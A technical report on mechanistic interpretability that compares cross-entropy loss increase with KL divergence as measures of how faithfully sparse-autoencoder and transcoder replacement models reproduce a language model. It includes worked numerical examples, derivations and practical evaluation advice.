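# KL divergence versus cross-entropy increase as measures of replacement-model fidelity

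## Replacement models and the two measures of fidelity

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore train a sparser component to imitate part of the model, replace that part with it, and study the altered model instead.

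The altered model is a replacement model, and it is a good guide to the original only to the extent that the two behave alike. Researchers commonly check this with one of two measures. The first is the increase in cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained to minimise, over a body of real text. The second is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the replacement model's output probability distribution departs from the original's.

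### What gets replaced

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands, comes next. Its last layer produces a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. In this report, p is the original model's distribution and q is the replacement model's. Both fidelity measures compare p with q at many positions in a text.

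A transformer (the standard design for language models) carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. Any of these intermediate vectors is called an activation. The sparse components differ in which activation they take as input and which one they approximate.

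A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation and tries to produce the same activation again, using only a few active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation, h is a long list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The SAE's L0 is the average number of active features per token. Usually h is much longer than x. For example, Bricken and colleagues broke the activations of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

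A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders because SAEs describe activations without explaining the MLP's computation. Tracing a feature before the MLP to a feature after it with SAEs still requires going through a great many neurons, and the result holds only for the input being studied. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the connection between two features splits into a part that depends on the input and a part that can be read directly from the weights. Transcoders can be very wide; those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

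A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all the MLPs of a model together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In the notation of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ

where a(ℓ′) holds the feature strengths at layer ℓ′ and W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) is the matrix through which those features write to layer ℓ. The attraction is shorter explanations. When a model amplifies the same feature over several layers in a row, a CLT can represent the whole chain as one feature.

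Inserting any of these components into the model is called splicing. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it using a site in the model and a function φ that turns one activation vector into another. The model runs as usual up to that site, φ is applied to the activation there, and the later layers continue from the output. If φ returns its input unchanged, this is the original model. If φ is the SAE, it is a replacement model. If φ always returns the zero vector, it is zero ablation, a common worst-case baseline. Splicing in a transcoder means dropping the MLP and adding the transcoder's output to the residual stream in its place.

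A replacement model can have one spliced component or dozens, and the number matters a good deal when interpreting any measure of its fidelity. In the "replacement model" that Ameisen and colleagues introduced, CLT features replace all the MLPs at once, so errors in earlier layers distort the inputs to later ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls this set-up error-propagating and distinguishes it from two less demanding ones: replacing every MLP but feeding each replacement the original model's clean activations, and replacing a single MLP while leaving the rest alone. Replacements that exactly reproduced each MLP's computation would score about the same under all three.

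Neither measure is useful for the "local" replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues build for a fixed prompt. This model adds each reconstruction error back in as a correction, so its outputs on that prompt match the original model's exactly. The loss increase and the KL divergence are therefore both zero, however poor the features are.

### Cross-entropy, loss increase and KL divergence

Cross-entropy scores a model against text that somebody actually wrote. At each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take its logarithm, and flip the sign. Then average over all N positions:

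CE(p) = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t)

where x_t is the true next token at position t, and p(x_t) is its probability given the text before it. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). For scale, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured 3.139 nats for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on their evaluation text. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 4% on the correct token (as a geometric mean).

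Since even a perfect copy of GPT-2 small would score 3.139 on that text, the replacement model's cross-entropy by itself gives no indication of fidelity. The useful quantity is the difference. Dunefsky and colleagues describe the procedure for a transcoder: run the original model on a large dataset and record its mean loss, swap the transcoder in for its MLP, record the mean loss again, and subtract. The result is the loss increase, ΔCE:

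ΔCE = CE(q) − CE(p) = (1/N) Σ log( p(x_t) / q(x_t) )

A loss increase of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean of the probability on the correct token has fallen by roughly 10%. The increase can be negative if the replacement model predicts the text better than the original does.

The KL divergence leaves the true next token out of the calculation. At a single position it is

KL(p||q) = Σ p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) )

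with the sum running over every token i in the vocabulary. In words: for each possible next token, take the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and average these logs using the original model's probabilities as weights. Researchers then average the result over positions, as with the loss. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order of the arguments matters. KL(q||p), the reverse KL, weights by the replacement model's probabilities and generally comes out different.

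The KL divergence uses real text only for the contexts in which the two models make their predictions, and doesn't compare those predictions with the text that follows. In practice, the two measures also require different information. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) compares cross-entropy with a related divergence and notes that cross-entropy needs only the probability of the observed symbol, while the divergence needs the whole next-symbol distribution.

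### Both measures at one position

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and the text so far is "She poured the". The original model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "tea", 0.3 to "milk" and 0.2 to "wine". The replacement model assigns them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The next token in the text is "tea".

| Next token | p | q | log(p/q) | p × log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea (correct) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.112 |
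| milk | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.288 | −0.086 |
| wine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The original model's loss at this position is −log 0.5 = 0.693 nats and the replacement model's is −log 0.4 = 0.916. The loss increase is 0.223 nats, which is the "tea" row of the fourth column. The KL divergence is the sum of the last column, 0.025 nats. It is much smaller here because "milk" gained the probability that "tea" lost, and the negative term for "milk" cancels most of the positive term for "tea".

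Now change one thing at a time. If the text had gone on with "milk", the loss increase would have been −0.288, and the replacement model would have looked better than the original. With "wine" it would have been exactly zero. The KL divergence stays at 0.025 in all three cases, since neither model's distribution has changed. (Weight the three possible loss increases by p and they average to 0.025 as well, which follows from the algebra linking the two measures.)

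If "tea" is still the correct token but the replacement model gives probabilities of 0.4 to "tea", 0.2 to "milk" and 0.4 to "wine", it now underrates "milk" and doubles the probability of "wine". The loss increase is still 0.223, because it depends only on the probability each model gives "tea", and neither has changed. The KL divergence rises to 0.095, nearly four times its previous value.

Researchers sometimes report a cruder measure alongside these two, top-1 agreement, which is the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely token. In the first version of the example, the replacement model has "tea" and "milk" tied at 0.4, so whether the models count as agreeing depends on how the software breaks ties, even though the KL divergence is only 0.025.

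The loss increase measures how much worse the replacement model predicts text than the original does, while the KL divergence measures how much its predictions differ from the original's. Two weather forecasters can have equally good records over a year and still disagree on most mornings, and comparing their records would not reveal the disagreement. For interpretability, the KL divergence seems more natural because the original model is the object of study, including its mistakes. But the loss increase came into use first as a standard measure for SAEs, and it remains very common.

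### How the measures came into use

SAEs and transcoders usually train on squared error, which can also be used to grade them. The usual form is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared error by the error from always predicting the average activation. However, squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, even though some directions affect the model's output more than others. If later layers depend heavily on one direction and don't use another, errors of the same size in each add equally to the squared error, but only the error in the first changes the model's predictions. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, likewise notes that FVU does not account for the causal effect of an error on the downstream loss.

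Researchers were comparing whole output distributions before the SAE papers of autumn 2023. In May of that year, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) tested written explanations of single neurons, in part by replacing a neuron's activations with the values that an explanation predicted. According to the web page *Automated Interpretability*, the score for this test used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

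Those papers relied mainly on the loss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) spliced an SAE into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so this is a loss increase of log(40/25), or 0.47 nats. They took this to suggest that their features missed some of the information in the layer, and proposed minimising the change in the model's outputs instead of the reconstruction error. They also used KL divergence, but to measure how close an edited model came to a target output as they patched in more features.

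Bricken and colleagues found that replacing the MLP activations of their one-layer model with the output of a 4,096-feature SAE raised the loss by 21% of the increase that zero ablation would cause, so they reported that the features recovered 79% of the loss. This is the origin of "loss recovered", a rescaled loss increase on which the original model scores 1 and zero ablation scores 0. Their largest dictionary reached 94.5%. They measured the effect on the model's predictions because SAE training does not use it, which makes it a fairly independent check on the features. They cautioned that they expected a long tail of features, in which explaining each further bit of loss takes more and more features.

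Support for KL divergence grew in 2024. In May, Braun and colleagues argued that SAEs had been trained to minimize the wrong quantity, squared error. A feature's contribution to squared error may correlate poorly with its importance to the model's behaviour, so an SAE can use much of its limited capacity on features that hardly matter. They trained their SAEs on the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and replacement models, but still evaluated the results by loss increase. A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported both measures for SAEs on OpenAI's own models.

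Gao and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence on squared error. When they held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the SAE, squared error followed a clean power law with both the KL divergence and the loss increase, so it is a decent proxy within one family of SAEs. It is less reliable for comparing designs, because at the same squared error, SAEs that keep only the k strongest features damaged GPT-2 small's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did.

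Reconstruction error and agreement with the original model's output can give very different impressions of fidelity. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. With all the MLPs replaced, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which I doubt many readers would guess from the reconstruction error. Part of the gap comes from errors that compound from layer to layer, and part from a deliberately hard test set, which left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

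Output measures also don't show whether a replacement model's features are interpretable. An SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature. Gao and colleagues point out that such an SAE would reconstruct activations perfectly but explain nothing. Its loss increase and KL divergence would both be zero. Researchers therefore usually report fidelity alongside L0 and some test of whether people can understand the features.

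Some papers continued to measure fidelity by cross-entropy loss after others had adopted KL divergence. *Gemma Scope* used the loss increase as its primary fidelity measure in August 2024, while noting that the field had no consensus on how to judge an SAE. Both kinds of measure were still in use in 2026, when *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reported loss recovered and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reported KL divergence with top-1 agreement.

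## How the loss increase and the KL divergence are related

The loss increase and the KL divergence both average, over the vocabulary, the log of the ratio of the original model's probability for a token to the replacement model's. The loss increase weights each token by how often it actually comes next, while the KL divergence weights it by the probability the original model gives it.

### The identity

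Fix one context, meaning all the text up to some position, and let D(i) be the true probability that token i comes next. Nobody knows D for natural text, but it is well defined as the frequencies one would see in an unlimited supply of text containing that context. The original model's expected loss is −Σ D(i) log p(i), and the replacement model's is −Σ D(i) log q(i). Subtracting gives

ΔCE = Σ D(i) log( p(i) / q(i) ) = E_D[log p − log q]

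where E_D is an average with D as the weights. The KL divergence is the same expression with p as the weights:

KL(p||q) = E_p[log p − log q]

The gap between the two is therefore

ΔCE − KL = Σ (D(i) − p(i)) log( p(i) / q(i) )

Each term multiplies the original model's error about the text, D(i) − p(i), by the change that the replacement made. The gap is zero if the original model is exactly right about the text or if the replacement changed nothing. It is also zero if the errors and the changes have nothing to do with each other, so that the positive and negative terms cancel. (ΔCE here is an expected value. A real text supplies only one draw from D at each position, so a measured loss increase also contains sampling noise.)

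If a vocabulary has two tokens, with p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.8, 0.2), the log ratios are log(0.5/0.8) = −0.470 and log(0.5/0.2) = 0.916. Their average under p is the KL divergence, 0.223 nats. For this p and q, it is the same regardless of which tokens appear in the text.

The loss increase depends on D. If D = (0.5, 0.5), the weights are the same as before and the loss increase is also 0.223. If D = (0.8, 0.2), the loss increase is 0.8 × (−0.470) + 0.2 × 0.916 = −0.193, so the replacement model predicts the text better than the original does, although the KL divergence is still 0.223. If D = (0.2, 0.8), the replacement's probabilities are further from D than the original's, and the loss rises by 0.639.

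### How far the loss can fall

Adding and subtracting Σ D(i) log D(i) puts the loss increase in another form:

ΔCE = KL(D||q) − KL(D||p)

The loss increase is the replacement model's divergence from the data minus the original model's, and neither term compares the two models with each other.

| D | KL from D to q | KL from D to p | ΔCE | KL from p to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.832 | 0.193 | 0.639 | 0.223 |
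| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.193 | −0.193 | 0.223 |

Since KL(D||q) cannot be negative, the loss can fall by at most KL(D||p). In the last row, q equals D, so the loss falls by exactly this amount. The loss increase has no upper limit, because it grows without bound as the probability q gives to a token that does occur approaches zero.

A replacement can lower the expected loss by at most the average KL(D||p), the part of the original model's loss that comes from its own mistakes. The rest of that loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. KL(D||p) should be small for a very good language model, which leaves little room for a replacement to lower the loss. If a replacement lowers the expected loss by 0.05 nats, the original model's predictions were at least 0.05 nats from the data distribution on average. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports some decreases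 in loss for SAEs at shallow layers of diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

### Text sampled from the original model

D is known if the original model generated the text, because each token is then sampled from p. Since D = p at every position, the expected loss increase on such text equals the KL divergence, however large the replacement's errors are.

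Researchers usually estimate the KL divergence between two language models p and q over whole strings by sampling strings from p and averaging log(p/q), which is the loss increase on those strings, because an exact sum would run over every possible string. This average is correct in expectation, but a finite sample can give a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes keeping the sampled strings but computing the full KL divergence over the vocabulary at each position, and proves that this has the same expected value and equal or lower variance. So even on text where the two measures agree in expectation, the loss increase is at least as noisy an estimate as the KL divergence computed at each position.

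The condition is easy to break by accident, because the sampling has to use the model's unmodified probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes D different from p, and so does dropping unlikely tokens, which many text generators do by default.

To get SAE training data that stayed within what each model had learned, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, generated text of roughly this kind from models including GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, giving each model only the marker that begins a document. They then measured the cross-entropy difference on the generated text and on web text such as FineWeb and the Pile. To the extent that the generated text follows p, the result on it estimates the KL divergence, while the web results include the extra term. It is somewhat uncertain how closely the generated text follows p. The divergence between the first tokens of the generated documents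 and the model's own first-token predictions ranged from 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.24 for Gemma 2B, but this is weak evidence about the rest of the text because it covers only one position per document.

Self-generated text also has different contexts from web text. The loss increase on self-generated text estimates the KL divergence on that text's contexts, and a replacement model may do better or worse on text that people write.

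### Small errors in the logits

Most replacement models that researchers take seriously are fairly close to the original, so it helps to know how the two measures behave when the error is small. Let δ(i) be the replacement model's logit for token i minus the original model's. Because softmax exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to 1,

log q(i) = log p(i) + δ(i) − log E_p[e^δ]

Putting this into the two definitions gives

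KL = log E_p[e^δ] − E_p[δ]

ΔCE = log E_p[e^δ] − E_D[δ]

and so ΔCE = KL + (E_p − E_D)δ, where (E_p − E_D)δ is short for E_p[δ] − E_D[δ]. This holds for errors of any size. It also holds for a single observed token, in which case E_D[δ] is just that token's logit change.

When δ is small, log E_p[e^δ] is approximately E_p[δ] + ½ Var_p(δ), where Var_p is the variance with p as the weights. This gives

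KL ≈ ½ Var_p(δ)

ΔCE ≈ ½ Var_p(δ) + (E_p − E_D)δ

The extra term is first-order, meaning it is proportional to δ rather than its square. It is positive if the replacement raises the logits of tokens to which the original model assigns too much probability, and negative if it raises the logits of tokens to which the original model assigns too little.

The KL divergence has no such term because it is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. The loss usually has a nonzero slope there. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) shows that, in general, the slope of the loss with respect to the logits is p − D and its curvature depends only on p. The two measures therefore have the same curvature and differ only in slope.

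In the example, the replacement raises one logit by 0.693 and lowers the other by 0.693 (adding the same amount to both would change nothing). *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) works through the same case with a model split evenly between "cup" and "glass", where a shift of ε each way gives a variance term of ε²/2. For ε = 0.693, that term is 0.240, while the exact KL divergence is 0.223. The variance is only the leading term of a series that *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) gives in full. Adding the next nonzero term lowers the estimate to 0.221.

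Now keep D = (0.8, 0.2) and shrink the error:

| Logit change | q | KL | First-order term | ΔCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.693 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.223 | −0.416 | −0.193 |
| ±0.347 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.059 | −0.208 | −0.149 |
| ±0.069 | (0.53, 0.47) | 0.0024 | −0.0416 | −0.0392 |

Halving the logit change cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter but only halves the first-order term. At a single position, the first-order term therefore dominates the change in loss more as the error shrinks, so a more accurate replacement does not necessarily make the two measures agree. In the last row, the change in loss is negative and its magnitude is about 16 times the KL divergence.

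*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) proves a bound with the same structure. The loss increase is at most m × d + ½m², where m is the largest logit change and d is the sum of |p(i) − D(i)| over the vocabulary. A better original model has a smaller d, which lowers the bound on the first-order effect.

The same expansion can start from the activation that a sparse component approximates. Let e be the reconstruction error, x̂ − x. A small error reaches the logits as roughly Je, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of sensitivities of the logits to that activation. In the form that *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives for small interventions,

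KL ≈ ½ eᵀ Jᵀ F J e, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Plain squared error, eᵀe, is also quadratic in the error, but it weights every direction equally. The shared quadratic form is probably part of why Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between squared error and KL divergence within one family of SAEs. If the errors keep pointing in similar directions as they shrink, both measures fall together.

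*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) adds that this formula is exact to second order even though it uses only J. A second-order expansion normally includes the network's curvature multiplied by the slope of the quantity being expanded. The KL divergence has zero slope at the starting point, so that term vanishes. The loss has a nonzero slope there, so its second-order expansion has to include the network's curvature.

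### Why training makes the measures track each other

Ordinary web text isn't sampled from the model under study, so D differs from p and the first-order term is rarely zero at any one position. But researchers average over many thousands of positions, and training gives a reason to expect much of this term to cancel in the average.

A small change to the original model's parameters changes the logits by some δ in each context. To first order, it changes the average loss over the training distribution by the average of (E_p − E_D)δ. If the model is at a minimum of its training loss, this average must be zero, because otherwise the parameter change or its reverse would lower the loss. So for any small logit change that the model's own parameters could have produced, only ½ Var_p(δ) remains, which is the KL divergence.

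Suppose the original model predicts (0.5, 0.5) in two contexts, while the true distribution is (0.8, 0.2) in one and (0.2, 0.8) in the other. A replacement that predicts (0.8, 0.2) in both lowers the loss by 0.193 in the first context and raises it by 0.639 in the second. The average increase is 0.223, which equals the KL divergence.

Another replacement might predict (0.8, 0.2) in the context where that is the true distribution and (0.2, 0.8) in the context where that is. Its KL divergence from the original is still 0.223 in each context, but the loss falls by 0.193 in both. To do this, it must distinguish two contexts that the original model treats the same. If a small parameter change could have moved the original model towards making that distinction, training would have made that change.

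This property is closely related to calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it gives a probability of 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show the connection by multiplying all string probabilities above some threshold by a factor s and renormalising. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has the same size as a measure of the model's miscalibration at that threshold. Rescaling could therefore lower a miscalibrated model's loss, so training should remove the miscalibration if the model is flexible enough to learn the rescaling.

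Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove a more general equivalence. A model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment from a matching family can lower its loss. Their adjustments add an amount to each log-probability and renormalise, as δ does here, but for whole answers. They then assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. This assumption is plausible, but they offer only partial theoretical support for it, and it does not cover improvements that are hard to learn. Calibration is also a much weaker condition than D = p. The original model in the two-context example is calibrated over the pair, since each token follows half the time, but it is wrong in both contexts.

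Suppose the replacement model multiplies every logit of the original model by a constant β, which makes the predictions flatter (β below 1) or sharper (β above 1). Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the slope of the loss at β = 1 is the original model's average loss minus the average entropy of its predictions. The entropy is the loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct, and computing it takes no extra model runs. If the loss and entropy are equal on the evaluation text, slightly flattening the predictions increases the loss and the KL divergence by the same amount. If the loss is higher, the original model is overconfident on that text, and slightly flattening its predictions lowers the loss but raises the KL divergence.

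The argument only partly covers a spliced SAE. If an SAE shrinks every activation by 5%, or shifts them all by a constant, a small change to the surrounding weights could have largely the same effect. But most of an SAE's error is more irregular than that, and no small parameter change would reproduce it. There is still reason to expect the first-order term to be small, because training an SAE on squared error never uses the true next token and so doesn't particularly favor errors that line up with D − p. This is a plausibility argument and could fail for a given SAE. It is weaker for a replacement trained on next-token loss, because that training directly favors making the term negative.

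Experiments on web text fit the prediction that the two measures move together. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, wesg (2024) compared SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The SAE reconstructions increased both KL divergence and loss by about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Xu replaced parts of the final hidden state with their average values in ten base models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In every model, replacing the parts along the directions that the output matrix amplifies least produced a KL divergence and a loss change several times those from random changes of the same length. Because these results are ratios to a baseline, they are better evidence that the measures rise together than that they are equal.

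The argument is much weaker when the model or the text departs from pretraining. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning do not minimise cross-entropy, so the slope need not be zero. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral-7B tuned with direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and one fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy were better calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. For a chat model, or for a base model on text unlike its training data, the loss increase could be well above or below the KL divergence.

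### The claim that the two are equal

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders, 2024), a LessWrong post from February 2024, reported loss increases for SAEs spliced into GPT-2 small. A reader asked in the comments whether this measure was equivalent to the KL divergence between the original and spliced models. Anders first answered that the two were subtly different, because the formula for the loss increase lacked the factor p found in the KL divergence. Joseph Miller, another researcher, replied that the target distribution in training gives probability 1 to the actual next token and 0 to all others, so the missing factor "would just be 1". Anders accepted this, and the two concluded that the loss increase equals the KL divergence.

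Anders's first answer was correct. Miller's description of the training target is accurate and explains why cross-entropy reduces to the log-probability of a single token. But the weight that becomes 1 comes from the data distribution, D, while the weight in KL(p||q) is the original model's probability, which is 1 only if the original model is certain.

In the running example, suppose the next token is the one q favours. The target is then (1, 0), and the loss increase is log(0.5/0.8) = −0.470. If the other token comes next, the loss increase is 0.916. The average of these two values equals the KL divergence, 0.223, only when they are weighted by the original model's probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5.

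The same disagreement came up that April in the comments on another LessWrong post, *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A commenter objected that the equivalence would require the difference between two divergences involving the data, KL(D||q) − KL(D||p), to equal the divergence between the two models, KL(p||q). The objection is right because these quantities are not equal in general. They are equal at every position if D = p, and they are equal on average over a text if the first-order term cancels.

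Anders studied a base model on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's web-text training data. The loss increase and the KL divergence may well have been close in that setting, which would make the mistake hard to catch from the numbers alone.

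## How to compute both measures on the same text

Both measures come from the same two sets of logits, so computing the second adds little work to computing the first. The procedure, in outline, is:

```
for each batch of text:
    logits_p = original_model(batch)
    logits_q = spliced_model(batch)
    logp = log_softmax(logits_p in 32-bit precision)
    logq = log_softmax(logits_q in 32-bit precision)
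    for each scored position t:
        x = the token that really comes next
        dce[t] = logp[t, x] - logq[t, x]
        kl[t]  = sum over tokens i of
                 exp(logp[t, i]) * (logp[t, i] - logq[t, i])
    save dce and kl, discard the logits
report mean, standard error and percentiles
```

Both models must process the same tokens. A model's loss may be 0.01 nats at the end of a stock phrase and 10 nats on an unfamiliar surname, but most of this variation cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from the other's at each position. If the models processed different text, the variation would remain in the difference.

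PyTorch's built-in function for KL divergence, `kl_div`, takes the log-probabilities of q first and p second, the reverse of the order in KL(p||q). Its default average also divides by the vocabulary size, so for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the result is about 50,000 times too small.

A useful first test is to splice in a function that returns the original activation unchanged. Both measures should then be zero apart from rounding. This catches misaligned tokens and faulty code, but it can't catch a sparse component in the wrong place, because returning the original activation changes nothing wherever it is done. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* read the MLP's input after a normalisation step, and the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 predict the MLP's output after a further normalisation step. If the FVU is much worse than the published figure,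 the component is probably on the wrong side of one of these steps.

### Which text and which positions

A replacement model can be accurate in some contexts and poor in others, so both averages depend on the text. General claims about fidelity are usually based on web text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured KL divergence and top-1 agreement for whole replacement models on 200 batches of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

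Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead measured KL divergence at every position of 5 million tokens sampled from the model they were studying, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. They point out that many of these tokens are nearly certain. Even the model from before the reasoning training had the same top token at about 61% of positions. Easy tokens lower the averages of both measures, so a low value on text with many of them is weaker evidence of fidelity than the same value on harder text.

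*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* used much narrower text. It studies how language models extract facts, update stored memories and answer from them, with 50 prompts per operation at each model size. It measures KL divergence at one position per prompt, just after a fragment of JSON (a structured data format) that leads the model to give its answer. This is a sensible check on the prompts whose circuits the paper later traces, but weak evidence about other text. Each model's average also rests on only 150 positions, so the gap between the lowest and highest top-1 agreement among the models, 97.3% and 98.7%, is two prompts.

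Filtering positions by the true next token can distort the loss increase. For example, the test set of Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly. The loss increase, unlike top-1 agreement, depends on the true token, and this filter would keep only positions where the true token was the original model's top prediction. At those positions, the loss would rise whenever the replacement model gave that token a lower probability than the original model did.

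In the "She poured the" example, the KL divergence is 0.025, but keeping only the cases where "tea" comes next gives a loss increase of 0.223, even if the text follows p exactly. Filtering only on the original model's confidence avoids this problem, because that confidence doesn't depend on which token follows.

Shabalin and Piotrowski discarded the first two positions of each sequence. The model has little context there, and transformers tend to process the first few tokens differently from later ones. Many transformers have very large activations on the first token, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parts of an attention layer that matter almost exclusively on the first few tokens. A single position with a KL divergence of 5 nats adds 0.04 nats to the average over a 128-token sequence.

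Replacing the activation at a position can affect both measures even if that position is left out of the average, because later tokens still attend to it. Keeping the original activation there in the spliced model removes this effect. Both choices are defensible, but they can give different numbers. The last token in each sequence has a KL divergence but no next token to score, so dropping it from both measures is simplest.

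### Replacing several layers at once

With several components, the result depends on what each one takes as input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares three protocols on a small four-layer model:

| Protocol | MLPs replaced in one run | Input to each transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | One | The original model's activation |
| Clean-input | All | The original model's activation |
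| Error-propagating | All | The activation left by the earlier replacements |

The single-layer protocol requires a separate run for each layer, and researchers average the results or plot them by layer. It is the best way to find a weak component. For a CLT, replacing one MLP also requires computing the features of every earlier layer, since they all contribute to that MLP's reconstructed output.

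In the clean-input protocol, the original model runs first and the software saves the input to every MLP. The transcoders read these saved inputs, and their outputs replace all the MLP outputs together. The reconstruction errors still add up in the residual stream and reach the logits, but no transcoder's input contains another's errors. However, the replacement model can't run without the original. If the first transcoder loses information, the second still receives it from the saved activations, so the test can miss that loss.

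Giving clean inputs to several SAEs on the residual stream makes little sense. Each SAE overwrites the whole stream with its reconstruction of the original activation, so the result is the same as splicing in only the last one.

The error-propagating protocol, which Ameisen and colleagues use for their full replacement model, is the strictest of the three because the attention layers also run on the altered activations and the transcoders receive inputs unlike those they trained on. It is the right protocol for testing a claim that the sparse components can replace the MLPs by themselves.

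Inserting replacement layers one at a time or all together can change the result several-fold. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, transcoders trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats when inserted singly, and by 0.56 to 0.99 nats when all four were inserted together. Four times the single-layer range is 0.52 to 0.76 nats, so adding up the single-layer results would probably have understated the combined increase.

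The 28-layer model that Hu and colleagues used allows 2²⁸ (about 268 million) combinations of original and replaced layers. They tested replacing only the first k layers, only the last k layers, and each layer alone. All of these partial replacements had a lower KL divergence than the full replacement, which is some evidence that later components weren't masking large errors made by earlier ones.

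### Why a local replacement model always scores zero

To build a local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one), the normalisation denominators, and the output y of every MLP. They then compute the CLT's reconstruction ŷ and store the error, y − ŷ, for every layer and position. The local model uses the recorded attention patterns and denominators, and adds the stored error to each reconstruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the same components.

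On the same prompt, the first MLP's replacement receives the same input as the original MLP. The CLT produces ŷ and the correction adds y − ŷ, so the sum is y. The next layer then receives its original input, and the same holds for each later layer, up to the logits. So q = p at every position, and both measures are zero.

Even a CLT that always produced zero would pass, because the stored error would be the whole MLP output. The errors alone guarantee the match. Freezing attention and normalisation instead makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, and therefore easier to trace.

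In practice, the match is exact only up to rounding. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds a local replacement model for an image generator and also stores a correction for the small numerical differences that arise when the software recomputes attention outputs from saved patterns.

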